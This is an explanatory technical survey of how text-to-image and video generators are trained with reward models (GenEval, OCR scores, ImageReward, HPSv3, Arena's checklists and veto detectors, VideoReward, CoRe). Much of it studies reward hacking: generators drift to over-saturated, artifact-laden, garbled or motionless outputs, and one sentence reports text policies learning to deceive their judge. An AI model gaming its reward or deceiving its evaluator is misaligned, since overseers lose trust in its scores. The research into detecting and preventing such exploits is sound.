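Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 short prompts from templates, such as "a photo of a/an [COLOR] [OBJECT]". The objects come from a standard list of 80 everyday things, the colours from a list of 11, and the numbers are 2, 3 or 4. Some prompts ask for two objects in a given position or in two different colours. None combines a count, a colour and a position, but the same tools could check a prompt such as "three red cups to the left of a book":

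1. **Count.** An object detector outlines everything it recognizes and gives each object a confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose it reports three cups above 0.9 and a fourth, really a reflection, at 0.4. GenEval ignores anything below 0.9 when counting, because detectors often report extra copies with low confidence. The count is therefore three. For the book, the usual threshold of 0.3 is enough.
2. **Colour.** The program cuts out each cup and replaces the background with grey. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, then picks the colour name that fits best. It has to pick red all three times.
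3. **Position.** The program compares the centres of the boxes around the objects. A cup counts as left of the book only if the distance between them exceeds a minimum that depends on their size. The developer also has to decide whether all three cups must pass.

GenEval gives a picture 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. If a prompt asks for three cups, a picture with all three in the right place but one in the wrong color would score 0, the same as a picture with no cups. A training reward can give partial credit. The reward for counting could be 1 − |found − requested| / requested, which gives 0.67 for two cups out of three.

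To test GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 pictures. It agreed with the annotators on 83% of verdicts, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time. It could mistake overlapping objects of the same kind for a single object, and background showing through a hole could spoil its colour check. Its detector also did worse on clip art than on realistic pictures.

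These figures describe pictures from 2023 and earlier, and the detector is less reliable on newer ones. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generators, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 of its own pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) met the requirements. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, and the audit left out the pictures that GenEval had passed, so it doesn't estimate how often GenEval accepts bad ones. But if most of the rejections are mistakes, training against this detector would push a good generator towards pictures that an old network can easily recognize.

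### Checking text by reading it back

For text, the prompt asks for a quoted string, and a text reader, a program that recognizes letters in images, reads the finished picture. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), a later analysis of Flow-GRPO, gives the reward in the released code:

**reward = 1 − min(d, ℓ) / ℓ**

Here ℓ is the length of the requested string and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn the recognized text into the requested one. The program first removes spaces and converts everything to lower case. If the prompt asks for "OPEN DAILY" and the recognized text is "OPEN DALY", one of nine letters is missing and the reward is 8/9, or about 0.89.

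If the requested string appears anywhere in the recognized text, the program sets d to zero. If the request was for "OPEN DAILY", a shop sign with those words in the middle of several lines of gibberish would get the maximum score.

The average reward is also easy to misread as a success rate. On a sample of 200 test prompts, the analysis found that the average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, while the share of pictures with a reward of exactly 1 rose from 19% to 64%. The other 36% of the trained model's pictures still had errors in the requested text. These figures imply that the pictures with errors lost about 0.22 each on average, or roughly one letter in five.

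Most of the remaining errors were in strings that had been hard from the start. The researchers grouped the prompts by how many of 32 attempts the original model got right. After training, the success rate was 35% in the group where the original model had done worst and 93% in the group where it had done best. The original model almost never spelled the strings in the worst group correctly, so 35% is a large gain. Partial credit probably helped, because it gives a picture a higher score when its text is closer to correct.

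### What happened to the rest of the picture

The object and text rewards don't measure whether a picture looks good. Flow-GRPO reports very little reward hacking with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the object and text scores rose about as high, but image quality fell. When the reward came from a model of human preferences instead, training without the penalty made pictures generated from the same prompt look nearly identical. The penalty therefore seems to have helped more here than in the text experiments by Gao and colleagues, where it only made the policy stop changing sooner.

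*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reported a separate evaluation in which people still found Stable Diffusion 3's pictures less attractive after Flow-GRPO training on a text reader's score, although the pictures matched their prompts better. The paper's own method keeps updating the reward during training, using reference pictures from another generator, Qwen-Image. People rated that method's results above Flow-GRPO's on every measure in the text task. Updating the reward is similar to the fresh comparisons that helped the Pong agents, except that the new examples come from a model.

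### How image models exploit their rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares what went wrong when the same generator was trained on different rewards. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds pictures token by token, so the problems below are not limited to diffusion and flow models. Most runs lasted about 3,000 steps.

| Reward | What happened to the pictures |
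|---|---|
| HPS, a model of human preferences | striking but over-saturated colours, and objects that matched the prompt less well |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | simpler scenes centred on the objects, with less variety and realism |
| ORM, a vision-language model that checks the match with the prompt | the same as with the detector |
| HPS and the detector together | steadier improvement, but colours still over-saturated |

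Under all four rewards, the pictures also contained what the researchers call structural artifacts, such as tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, duplicate limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. A detector can recognize a bent racket as a racket, so the policy gets no extra reward for straightening it.

Hong and colleagues measured this blind spot by collecting 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing artifacts, and checking which picture each scorer rated higher.

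| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Clean picture lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The detector rarely scored the damaged picture higher. In 71% of pairs it gave both pictures the same score, and under GRPO pictures with the same score have the same advantage, so training does not discourage the damage. HPS never gave a tie, but it picked the undamaged picture only slightly more often than chance.

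The last row shows ArtifactReward, the researchers' own remedy. The reward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The researchers used an automatic procedure and about 200 example pictures to improve the wording of the question. The final prompt instructs the model to look for odd lighting, placement and blending, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

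GPT-4o rated pictures as more realistic when ArtifactReward was added to the other rewards. The 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored 0.547 for realism before training, 0.517 after training on the detector alone, and 0.630 after training on both. Training on a narrow check doesn't always lower this score, since the detector alone raised it from 0.355 to 0.410 for the 1-billion-parameter version. However, Meta's benchmark showed that GPT-4o is a weak judge of pictures. ArtifactReward is also an AI judge, wrong on about a fifth of the pairs, and a policy might learn to exploit it in a longer run.

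### Letters that a program can read but a person wouldn't accept

Text readers have a similar weakness. They output a string of letters, so a badly drawn "R" that the program still recognizes counts the same as a perfect one. *TextPecker* (2026) adds a second model that marks letters with missing or extra strokes, and lowers the reward according to how many it finds. It also compares the requested text with the text in the picture word by word and divides the result by the word count of whichever is longer, so extra words lower the reward, which they don't do in Flow-GRPO.

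*TextAlign* (2026) instead asks a vision-language model three separate yes-or-no questions, about the text as a whole, the words and the shapes of the letters. Both methods can penalize faults that a text reader misses, but they again rely on a learned judge's opinion.

Developers of large image generators also use text readers to provide rewards. *TextRefine* (2026), a paper on editing the text on product posters, lists Seedream 2.0 and 3.0, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the systems trained this way. It argues that a single score is especially unsuitable for editing because it doesn't distinguish wrong wording from badly formed letters.

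One system from January 2026 shows how much a text reader's score leaves out. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) trains an image generator with PaddleOCRv5, a freely available text reader, and this reward:

**reward = completeness + similarity − penalty**

Completeness depends partly on the reader's confidence in each word, and similarity is based on edit distance. In the published examples, training corrected missing, extra and misordered letters. One requested string was "L'ARANCAEY FIMMNA,", which looks like a misreading of some other text, and the reward favours copying it exactly. All three terms score the text in the image, so the developers would need other rewards to improve a poster's layout, the objects around the text or the picture's overall look.

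## Arena's image training: combining human votes with rubrics

A text reader or an object detector can't tell whether a picture looks good, so developers also use reward models trained on people's choices between pictures. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote, trained one on about 5 million votes. In October 2026 its researchers described combining this reward model with checklists for each prompt to train two image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. Both then scored higher on Arena's own leaderboard.

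### Reward models that learned from people's choices

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are earlier reward models that appear often in this research. They all learn from human comparisons, much as InstructGPT's reward model does, but each uses comparisons made by different people on different images.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rank four to nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts from real users, which gave about 137,000 comparisons. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and the model trained on these rankings picked the preferred picture about as often.

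*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) instead collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Its web app showed two pictures for the user's prompt and replaced the rejected one with a new picture, repeating this until the user changed the prompt. PickScore, a model trained on about 584,000 of these choices, predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the researchers' friends and colleagues. The human figure is low partly because an outsider doesn't know what the user had in mind. PickScore also sometimes chose the more attractive picture over the one that matched the prompt better.

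In the collection of real users' prompts that ImageReward used, 28.5% mention the art site ArtStation and about 15% name one artist, Greg Rutkowski. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as plain sentences for *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2). Fifty-seven contractors then made 798,090 choices between pictures from nine generators and some photographs, and the researchers trained HPSv2 on these choices.

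*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added newer generators, better photographs and choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney, for a total of 1.17 million comparisons. HPSv3 gives each picture a range of plausible scores instead of one number, so that doubtful labels have less influence. This raised accuracy on its own test only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. Replacing CLIP, the network behind PickScore and HPSv2, with a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model helped far more, since accuracy on the same test was 63.5% with CLIP.

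The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent on the four sets of human choices, as Ma and colleagues report it.

| Reward model | ImageReward's test | PickScore's test | HPSv2's test | HPSv3's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPSv2's accuracy drops from 83.3% on its own test to 65.3% on HPSv3's, which includes pictures from newer generators. HPSv3 has aged too. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 at 59.4%. Reward models for pictures seem to need a steady supply of new comparisons, which Arena's leaderboard produces every day.

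### Arena's 5 million votes

On Arena's site, people see pictures that two unnamed models made from the same prompt and vote for one. A June snapshot from Arena (2026) lists 66 models and about 5.4 million votes.

Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and poor prompts, then trained a reward model on votes from April 2025 to June 2026. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and added a layer that outputs one score. During training they made small random changes to each picture's brightness, contrast and colours and added faint noise, so the model would rely less on such surface features.

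To see how much the votes mattered, they repeated the later image training with reward models trained on fewer votes. An AI judge compared each trained generator's pictures with the original generator's. The trained generator won 53.7% of the time with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. The difference between 100,000 and 500,000 is small enough to be chance.

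### What a preference score overlooks

When the preference score was the only reward, it kept rising after the pictures had begun to get worse.

Ban and colleagues measured quality by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare pictures from the trained and untrained FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no overall change. The win rate peaked at 50.7% when training used Arena's reward model alone, and it never reached 50% with PickScore alone. For Ideogram-4, the best win rates were 26.6% and 33.4%, so this training made a good generator much worse.

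Most of the loss came from pictures matching their prompts less well, which worsened under both reward models as training went on. With Arena's model, the pictures stayed at least as attractive as before. A single score allows this because a gain in appearance can outweigh a failure to follow the prompt. If better lighting adds 0.5 to the score and leaving out a requested object subtracts 0.3, a picture with both changes scores 0.2 higher.

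Other preference models have similar weaknesses. Kao and colleagues trained a generator with HPSv3 as the reward. After 500 training steps, when prompted for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Ma and colleagues found that using PickScore to choose and refine pictures led to over-saturated colours.

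### A checklist for what the prompt asks for

To keep the generator faithful to the prompt, Ban and colleagues reused a method from an earlier Arena paper, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026). Before training, a Gemini model split each of 10,000 prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt on average. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions for each picture, and the reward was the share answered "yes".

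Some checklist questions depend on others. One prompt is for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, and its checklist has 16 questions. Three of them cover the skulls: whether there are any, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no skulls, the program marks all three "no" without asking the last two. A picture that gets everything else right then earns 13/16, or about 0.81. If there is no mandala, the picture fails eight questions and can earn at most 0.5. The main subject therefore counts for more than a detail without anyone having assigned weights.

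This checklist isn't enough by itself either. Training on it alone gave a win rate of 36.6%, because the pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style.

### A checklist for what it doesn't ask for

Combining the preference score with the first checklist worked much better, with a win rate of 58.9%, but the generator began adding things that made its pictures easier to score. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

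Scale AI's study of medical rubrics had found much the same problem in text, where rewarding answers for including things made them long and less relevant. Arena's remedy is a second checklist of roughly 26,000 questions about unwanted content. For the mandala, one question is whether the background is plain white with nothing else added. Every strict prompt also gets a question about whether the picture is free of prominent objects, scenery or decoration not requested in the prompt.

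That last question would be unfair for a prompt such as "cat in red moccasins", which leaves nearly everything open. A Gemini model therefore sorted the prompts into 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open, and the second checklist applies only to strict ones, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, their labels matched Gemini's on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time. But Gemini missed 22 of the 122 prompts they considered strict, so the second checklist probably isn't applied to some requests for plain pictures.

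Applying the second checklist to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%. In one example, it removed the unwanted decoration but also turned a harmless background into flat white.

### Two exploits among 205 failures

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the generator they had trained with the preference score and both checklists. The generator repeatedly added garbled text, for example on a napkin in a scene that called for no writing. It also repeatedly drifted towards a photographic style. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX.2-dev kept the style, but the trained version produced something close to a photo.

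The researchers wrote a detector for each fault, again using Qwen3.6-27B. Garbled text is visible in a single picture, so the first detector checks each picture on its own. Judging whether a picture looks too much like a photo is harder, so the second detector compares the new picture with one the original generator made for the same prompt and picks the one that looks more like a photo. It makes this comparison in both orders, and only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

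### How the scores combine

The preference score and the two checklist scores have different scales, so Ban and colleagues normalize each of them separately:

**z = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation**

A batch has 1,152 pictures, 24 for each of 48 prompts. Suppose a picture's preference score is 5.4 in a batch with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Its normalized preference score is +1.2. If its share of "yes" answers on the checklist is 0.81, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12, its normalized checklist score is +0.5. Without normalization, typical differences in preference would count about 17 times as much as typical differences on the checklist.

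The detectors don't add a score of their own. They act as a veto on the preference score:

**preference after veto = z − v × max(z, 0)**

Here v is 1 if a detector that applies to the prompt finds its exploit, and 0 otherwise.

| Preference score | Exploit found? | After the veto |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | no | +1.2 |
| +1.2 | yes | 0 |
| −0.5 | no | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | yes | −0.5 |

The full reward is then:

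**reward = preference after veto + requested content + gate × unwanted content**

The gate is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. If the prompt for the picture above is strict and the picture scores +0.2 on the second checklist, its reward is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.9. If the text in the picture were garbled, the reward would be 0.7.

A picture without an exploit only keeps its existing score. If it earned a bonus instead, the generator could learn to exploit the detectors too. For example, it could earn the bonus for clean text by never drawing any letters, even where a shop sign would have improved the picture. In the experiments, using the detectors as an extra reward gave a win rate of 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore as the preference model, the win rates were 41.9% and 57.1%.

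The veto is fairly mild, though. Because zero is the batch average, a picture full of gibberish can still score higher than a clean one that the reward model rates below average. The gibberish picture can also get full marks on the checklists.

#### From the reward to the generator

For the training itself, the researchers used DiffusionNFT, a method that doesn't need the random steps that Flow-GRPO adds. The generator makes finished pictures in the ordinary way. The training program then mixes each one with noise and has the network predict the velocity, as in a flow model's original training. It subtracts the average reward for the prompt from the picture's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the batch, which gives an advantage A. With the paper's settings, the prediction that minimizes the loss for that picture is:

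**old prediction + (A / 5) × (true velocity − old prediction)**

A picture with an advantage of +1 moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards that picture, and one with an advantage of −1 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. The program limits the advantage to between −5 and +5.

### Did the extra rewards help?

The table shows percentage win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev for each version of the reward. GPT-5.4 judged the same pictures as a check on Gemini.

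| Reward | Arena's model, Gemini | Arena's model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| + requested content | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| + unwanted content | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| + detectors | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

The first checklist clearly helps, but the benefit of the second is less certain. The second adds 5.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 7.4 points in the four columns from left to right, so only two columns show a real difference.

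The second checklist raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3% on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that were not used in development.

The detectors did not raise the win rate, but they changed which prompts the generator won. It won more often on clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, and less often on composition. The generator trained with detectors lost to the original on 234 prompts and the one trained without them lost on 204, but only 92 prompts were common to both sets. The researchers therefore averaged the two training runs' changes to the network's weights, which gave the best result in every column.

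The two AI judges also gave conflicting results on the value of Arena's votes. Gemini preferred the generators trained with Arena's reward model, while GPT-5.4 preferred those trained with PickScore, which was trained on about a tenth as many choices. The win rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of five saved versions from each training run using the same 1,000 prompts they used to measure the win rates. They ran each experiment only once.

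### The leaderboard gains

Human votes are better evidence. Ban and colleagues entered their generators on Arena's leaderboard, where voters could not see which model had made each picture.

| Generator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

These scores work like chess ratings. On the usual scale, FLUX.2-dev's gain of 69 points means people would prefer the trained version about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4's gain of about 20 points corresponds to 53%. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the gain is between 50 and 88 points for FLUX.2-dev and between 6 and 33 for Ideogram-4. FLUX.2-dev's improvement is solid, but Ideogram-4's may be very small.

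The FLUX.2-dev entry in the table is the averaged generator. It scored 12 points higher than the version without detectors, which reached 1190, but that difference is within the margin of error. Ideogram-4 used no detectors because the researchers saw no clear exploits after the first round of training. It needed an extra reward for text because training had damaged its lettering.

In early September, the trained Ideogram-4 scored higher than every other open model on the leaderboard but well below the best closed ones. Arena listed an OpenAI model at 1384 in June.

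Arena's researchers trained on votes and prompts from Arena's users, then reported a score from Arena's leaderboard. The leaderboard votes were blind and the pictures were new, so this wasn't the same as training on the test answers. But the reward model had learned the tastes of the people who would later judge the result, and competitors don't have the same 5 million votes. Rank on this leaderboard also has commercial value, and Microsoft AI headlined a 2026 announcement *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*.

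Scores seem to depend a lot on who votes and on which prompts. On Arena, the original Ideogram-4 was 71 points ahead of the original FLUX.2-dev, but on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which also uses people's votes, the gap was 11 points. Testing the trained generators on that leaderboard would show whether their gains carry over to other voters.

The method doesn't depend entirely on private data. The researchers plan to release 1,000 of the training prompts. Training on these with PickScore, which anyone can download, gave a 61.5% win rate, with Gemini as the judge.

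### Learning the rules from 256 comparisons

Kao and colleagues tried to do without a large preference model. Their method, AutoRubric-T2I, searches for a short list of rules that explains people's choices, and needs only 256 comparisons to find it.

First, Gemini 3 Flash reads each prompt, looks at both pictures and explains why people preferred one of them. It turns its explanations into general rules. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then gives the probability that each picture satisfies each rule. The method fits a weight w to every rule so that the following formula matches people's choices as well as possible:

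**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))**

Here d is picture A's probability of satisfying the rule minus picture B's. Suppose a rule about requested objects has a weight of 2 and one about lighting has a weight of 1. If A is ahead by 0.5 on objects and behind by 0.2 on lighting, the weighted sum is 0.8, and the formula gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with readable criteria in place of a network's hidden features.

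The fitting procedure also penalizes every weight, which pushes the weights of useless or repeated rules to exactly zero. The method keeps the 20 rules with the largest positive weights. It then finds comparisons that these rules get wrong, has Gemini write new rules to explain them, and fits the weights again, for ten rounds in all.

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the rules raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at scoring single pictures from 58.0% to 62.5%, ahead of HPSv3's 59.4%. But on HPSv3's own test, HPSv3 still led by 74.0% to 63.9%. Besides the 256 comparisons, the method used an existing reward model to choose them and needs further comparisons to decide which round's rules to keep.

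Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. The table shows the trained model's scores on two tests of how well pictures match short prompts.

| Reward | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
| Rules learned from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 62.7 |

HPSv3 made the generator worse on the second test, while rules learned from a tiny part of the same data made it slightly better. In a small study, 30 people chose between pictures from four generators on 20 prompts. They picked the picture from the generator trained with the rules 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The drawback is that the judge has to process each picture 20 times, which takes about 20 times as much computation as a reward model built on a vision-language model.

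AutoRubric-T2I applies the same 20 rules to every prompt, so none of them can cover details such as tiny skulls or cassettes, and the judge has to work out what each prompt requires. Arena's checklists state those requirements in advance. However, a developer can read AutoRubric-T2I's rules and weights to see what the generator is rewarded for, which isn't possible with a preference model trained on 5 million votes.

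### Exploits that nobody has listed

Arena's detectors cover only faults that someone has already noticed. A fault that occurs in 1 of every 200 failures would be missing from a sample of 205 about 36% of the time, and a single case might go unnoticed. Examining failures also can't reveal exploits that the evaluator misses, because those pictures count as successes. Training a generator with the detectors may also lead it to exploit new weaknesses, and Ban and colleagues did only one round of inspection and retraining.

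Arena's list leaves out some known faults. Hong and colleagues found bent rackets and duplicate limbs with every reward they tried. A bent racket would pass a checklist that only checks whether a racket is present, and neither of Arena's detectors checks shape. Only the preference score is left to discourage such damage, and older scorers do this poorly. In 118 of the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues collected, a widely used aesthetic predictor scored the damaged picture higher. Arena's reward model is much larger and was trained on newer pictures, so it may do better, but it would need the same test.

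Stopping training early works against any exploit, listed or not. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this only halts training before the pictures collapse and doesn't remove the cause. Choosing the best of five saved versions, as Arena's researchers did, has a similar effect, as long as the judge can see the fault.

A judge could also choose its own criteria. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes PickScore and HPSv3 for applying one standard to every prompt. Its judge starts from a few fixed criteria and adds others to suit the prompt and the pictures, such as physical plausibility for a video with a lot of movement and contact. It might therefore penalize a bent racket even if nobody had written a detector for one. But it learned this way of reasoning from a closed commercial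 model, and in Meta's experiment with text, the policies that learned to deceive both their judge and a stronger model were those trained with judges that had imitated the stronger model's reasoning.

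## VideoReward and CoRe: learned reward models for video

Like reward models for pictures, those for video mostly learn from human comparisons. VideoReward, released in January 2025 by the Chinese company Kuaishou and several universities, gives each clip separate scores for visual quality, motion and match with the prompt. CoRe, from September 2026, reports an experiment on how training against a video reward model fails and proposes a fix. In that experiment and several others, clips earned more reward as they moved less.

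### What video adds

A video has no answer key for the same reasons a picture has none, and it adds further problems. *Video Generation Models*, a survey by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes how small errors in single frames build up over time, so that a person's face or clothes may slowly change. Each frame can look fine on its own, so a judge has to compare frames to find the fault. Objects also have to move plausibly. A spoon that passes through the side of a cup is wrong however sharp the frames are. Consistency and movement also conflict, since a face is easiest to keep consistent when it stays still.

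Judges usually process only some of a video's frames. VideoReward samples two per second, or about ten from a five-second clip. If an object vanishes for a tenth of a second, the disappearance falls between two sampled frames four times out of five. Sampling more frames helps, but the judge must then process more images for every score. The clips also take a lot of computation to generate and handle. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts a single training sample at around 100,000 tokens.

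### VideoReward's three scores

To train VideoReward, Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, 2025) used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts. Professional annotators made 182,000 comparisons between pairs of clips, choosing the better clip or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment.

The annotators also rated every clip from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on comparisons were more accurate than those trained on ratings at every dataset size. Annotators could often tell which of two clips was better even when they had given both the same rating.

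VideoReward is a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with an added layer that outputs scores. It reads the frames, then the prompt. The visual and motion scores come from two markers placed between the frames and the prompt, so the prompt can't influence them. The text-alignment score comes from a marker after the prompt. A model that produces all three scores after the prompt can give the same clip different visual scores for different prompts.

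#### Learning from ties

The ordinary Bradley–Terry rule has no place for a tie. VideoReward uses an extended version:

**P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ × e^r(B))**

The probability that B wins has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The researchers set θ to 5. If two clips have equal scores, each wins with probability 1/6 and they tie with probability 2/3. If A scores 1.0 higher, A wins 35% of the time, B wins 7% and the rest are ties.

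A model trained with the ordinary rule often gave quite different scores to clips that people had rated equal. Training with the extended rule brought those scores closer together. This should matter for GRPO, which can magnify meaningless differences in score.

*SoliReward* (2025) also uses a loss that allows for ties, to reduce reward hacking. Its annotators label one clip at a time with a yes or no, which is cheaper and less noisy than comparing two. Training then pairs the labelled clips, including clips from different prompts. Accuracy improved as the reward model grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, but increasing it to 14 billion added little.

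#### Results on VideoGen-RewardBench

Liu and colleagues also built a test, VideoGen-RewardBench, from 26,500 pairs of clips made by newer video generators. The table gives accuracy in per cent. VideoScore and VisionReward are also learned reward models.

| Scorer | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, without ties | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 72.2 |
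| VisionReward, without ties | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| VideoScore, without ties | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| VideoReward, with ties | 61.3 | 59.7 | 66.0 | 53.8 |
| Random scores, with ties | 41.9 | 47.4 | 59.1 | 37.3 |

VideoScore did no better than guessing here, although it reached 71.7% on an older test of two-second clips from earlier generators. Video reward models go out of date much as image reward models do.

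VideoReward's score in the motion column is less impressive than it looks. When ties count, the test treats two close scores as a tie, using the threshold that gives each scorer its highest accuracy. Random scores do best on motion when every pair is treated as a tie, so their 59.1% accuracy implies that people saw no difference in motion in about 59% of pairs. VideoReward beat that by only seven points, its smallest margin in any column.

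Separate scores reveal some failures that a single total could hide. In one experiment, the researchers steered a generator towards higher visual and motion scores and ignored text alignment. By VideoReward's own scoring, the new clips beat the original generator's 86% of the time on visual quality and 93% on motion, but only 27% on text alignment. Liu and colleagues also warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in quality.

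### Why a nearly still clip can score well

Many of the visible faults in generated video occur in movement. Legs merge in mid-stride, hands change shape, and backgrounds flicker. A generator that stops moving things avoids most of these faults. A scorer that looks at frames one by one can't detect the missing movement, and one that measures consistency between frames gives a still video the highest score, because identical frames are perfectly consistent.

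Li, Gao and colleagues tested this on AI-edited videos in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026). They made three altered copies of each video. Two held frames for progressively longer, which makes the motion choppy, and the third showed only the first frame. Then they checked which of the four versions a reward model scored highest. A random pick would be an altered copy 75% of the time.

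VideoReward's overall score rated an altered copy above the original in 76% of cases, which is no better than chance. Its motion-quality score did so in 98% of cases, rising on average from −0.65 for the original videos to −0.13 for the frozen ones. The text-alignment score, which isn't meant to assess movement, rated an altered copy higher in only 22% of cases, perhaps because a frozen clip no longer shows the action in the prompt.

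People did not have this trouble. In a study with 25 raters, 96% of votes went to the original over the mildest alteration. The raters mostly saw videos from a different editing system, but that can't explain such a large gap.

VideoReward was trained on clips generated from text, so edited videos differ somewhat from its training data. But the same thing happens with generated clips. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open video generator, using the image reward model HPSv3 to score its frames. The HPSv3 score rose from 4.70 to 8.10, while the dynamic degree fell from 48.61 to 4.86. Dynamic degree, a VBench benchmark measure, is roughly the percentage of clips in which a program detects substantial movement. VideoReward's motion-quality score rose from −0.34 to 0.47 as movement decreased. Using that score as the reward also reduced movement.

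*Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports a milder case. When the researchers applied ImageReward to randomly chosen frames, motion dropped by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend scoring only the last frame.

#### Putting the movement back

To counter the loss of movement, Fu and colleagues added a reward based on a program that tracks how far pixels move between frames. This slowed the loss but didn't stop it. A reward for movement is also easy to exploit, because shaking the whole picture moves the pixels too.

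Fu and colleagues had more success when they replaced some of the generator's own clips during training with selected clips from other sources, including stronger generators. Dynamic degree ended at 44.41, close to where it began, and the HPSv3 score still reached 7.32. They caution that more movement by this measure is not necessarily better movement.

Li, Gao and colleagues instead changed the reward model, giving it the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. They trained it on pairs of videos to score the original above a frozen or choppy copy. Other pairs trained it to score the original above a copy with random jitter, so that movement alone would not earn a high score. On the test with four versions, it never scored an altered copy above the original, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human quality ratings.

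They then used it to fine-tune a video editor. The amount of motion in its videos stayed about the same, whereas a reward that combined prompt matching, faithfulness to the source video and consistency between frames had cut motion by 61%. With another generator, however, the same combined reward increased motion by 19%.

### CoRe: training against a frozen reward model

In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) followed one such failure step by step. They also used Wan2.1-1.3B, but their reward model scores noisy latents, the compressed versions of clips that video generators work on, rather than finished video. This avoids turning latents back into pixels, which takes a lot of computation. To score the latents, the reward model uses features from inside the generator's own network.

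This setup also changes how the generator learns. The training program traces the score back through the network and works out how to change each number in the latent to raise the score, whereas Flow-GRPO reinforces the better samples. Tracing the score back is efficient, but it is also an efficient way to find the reward model's mistakes.

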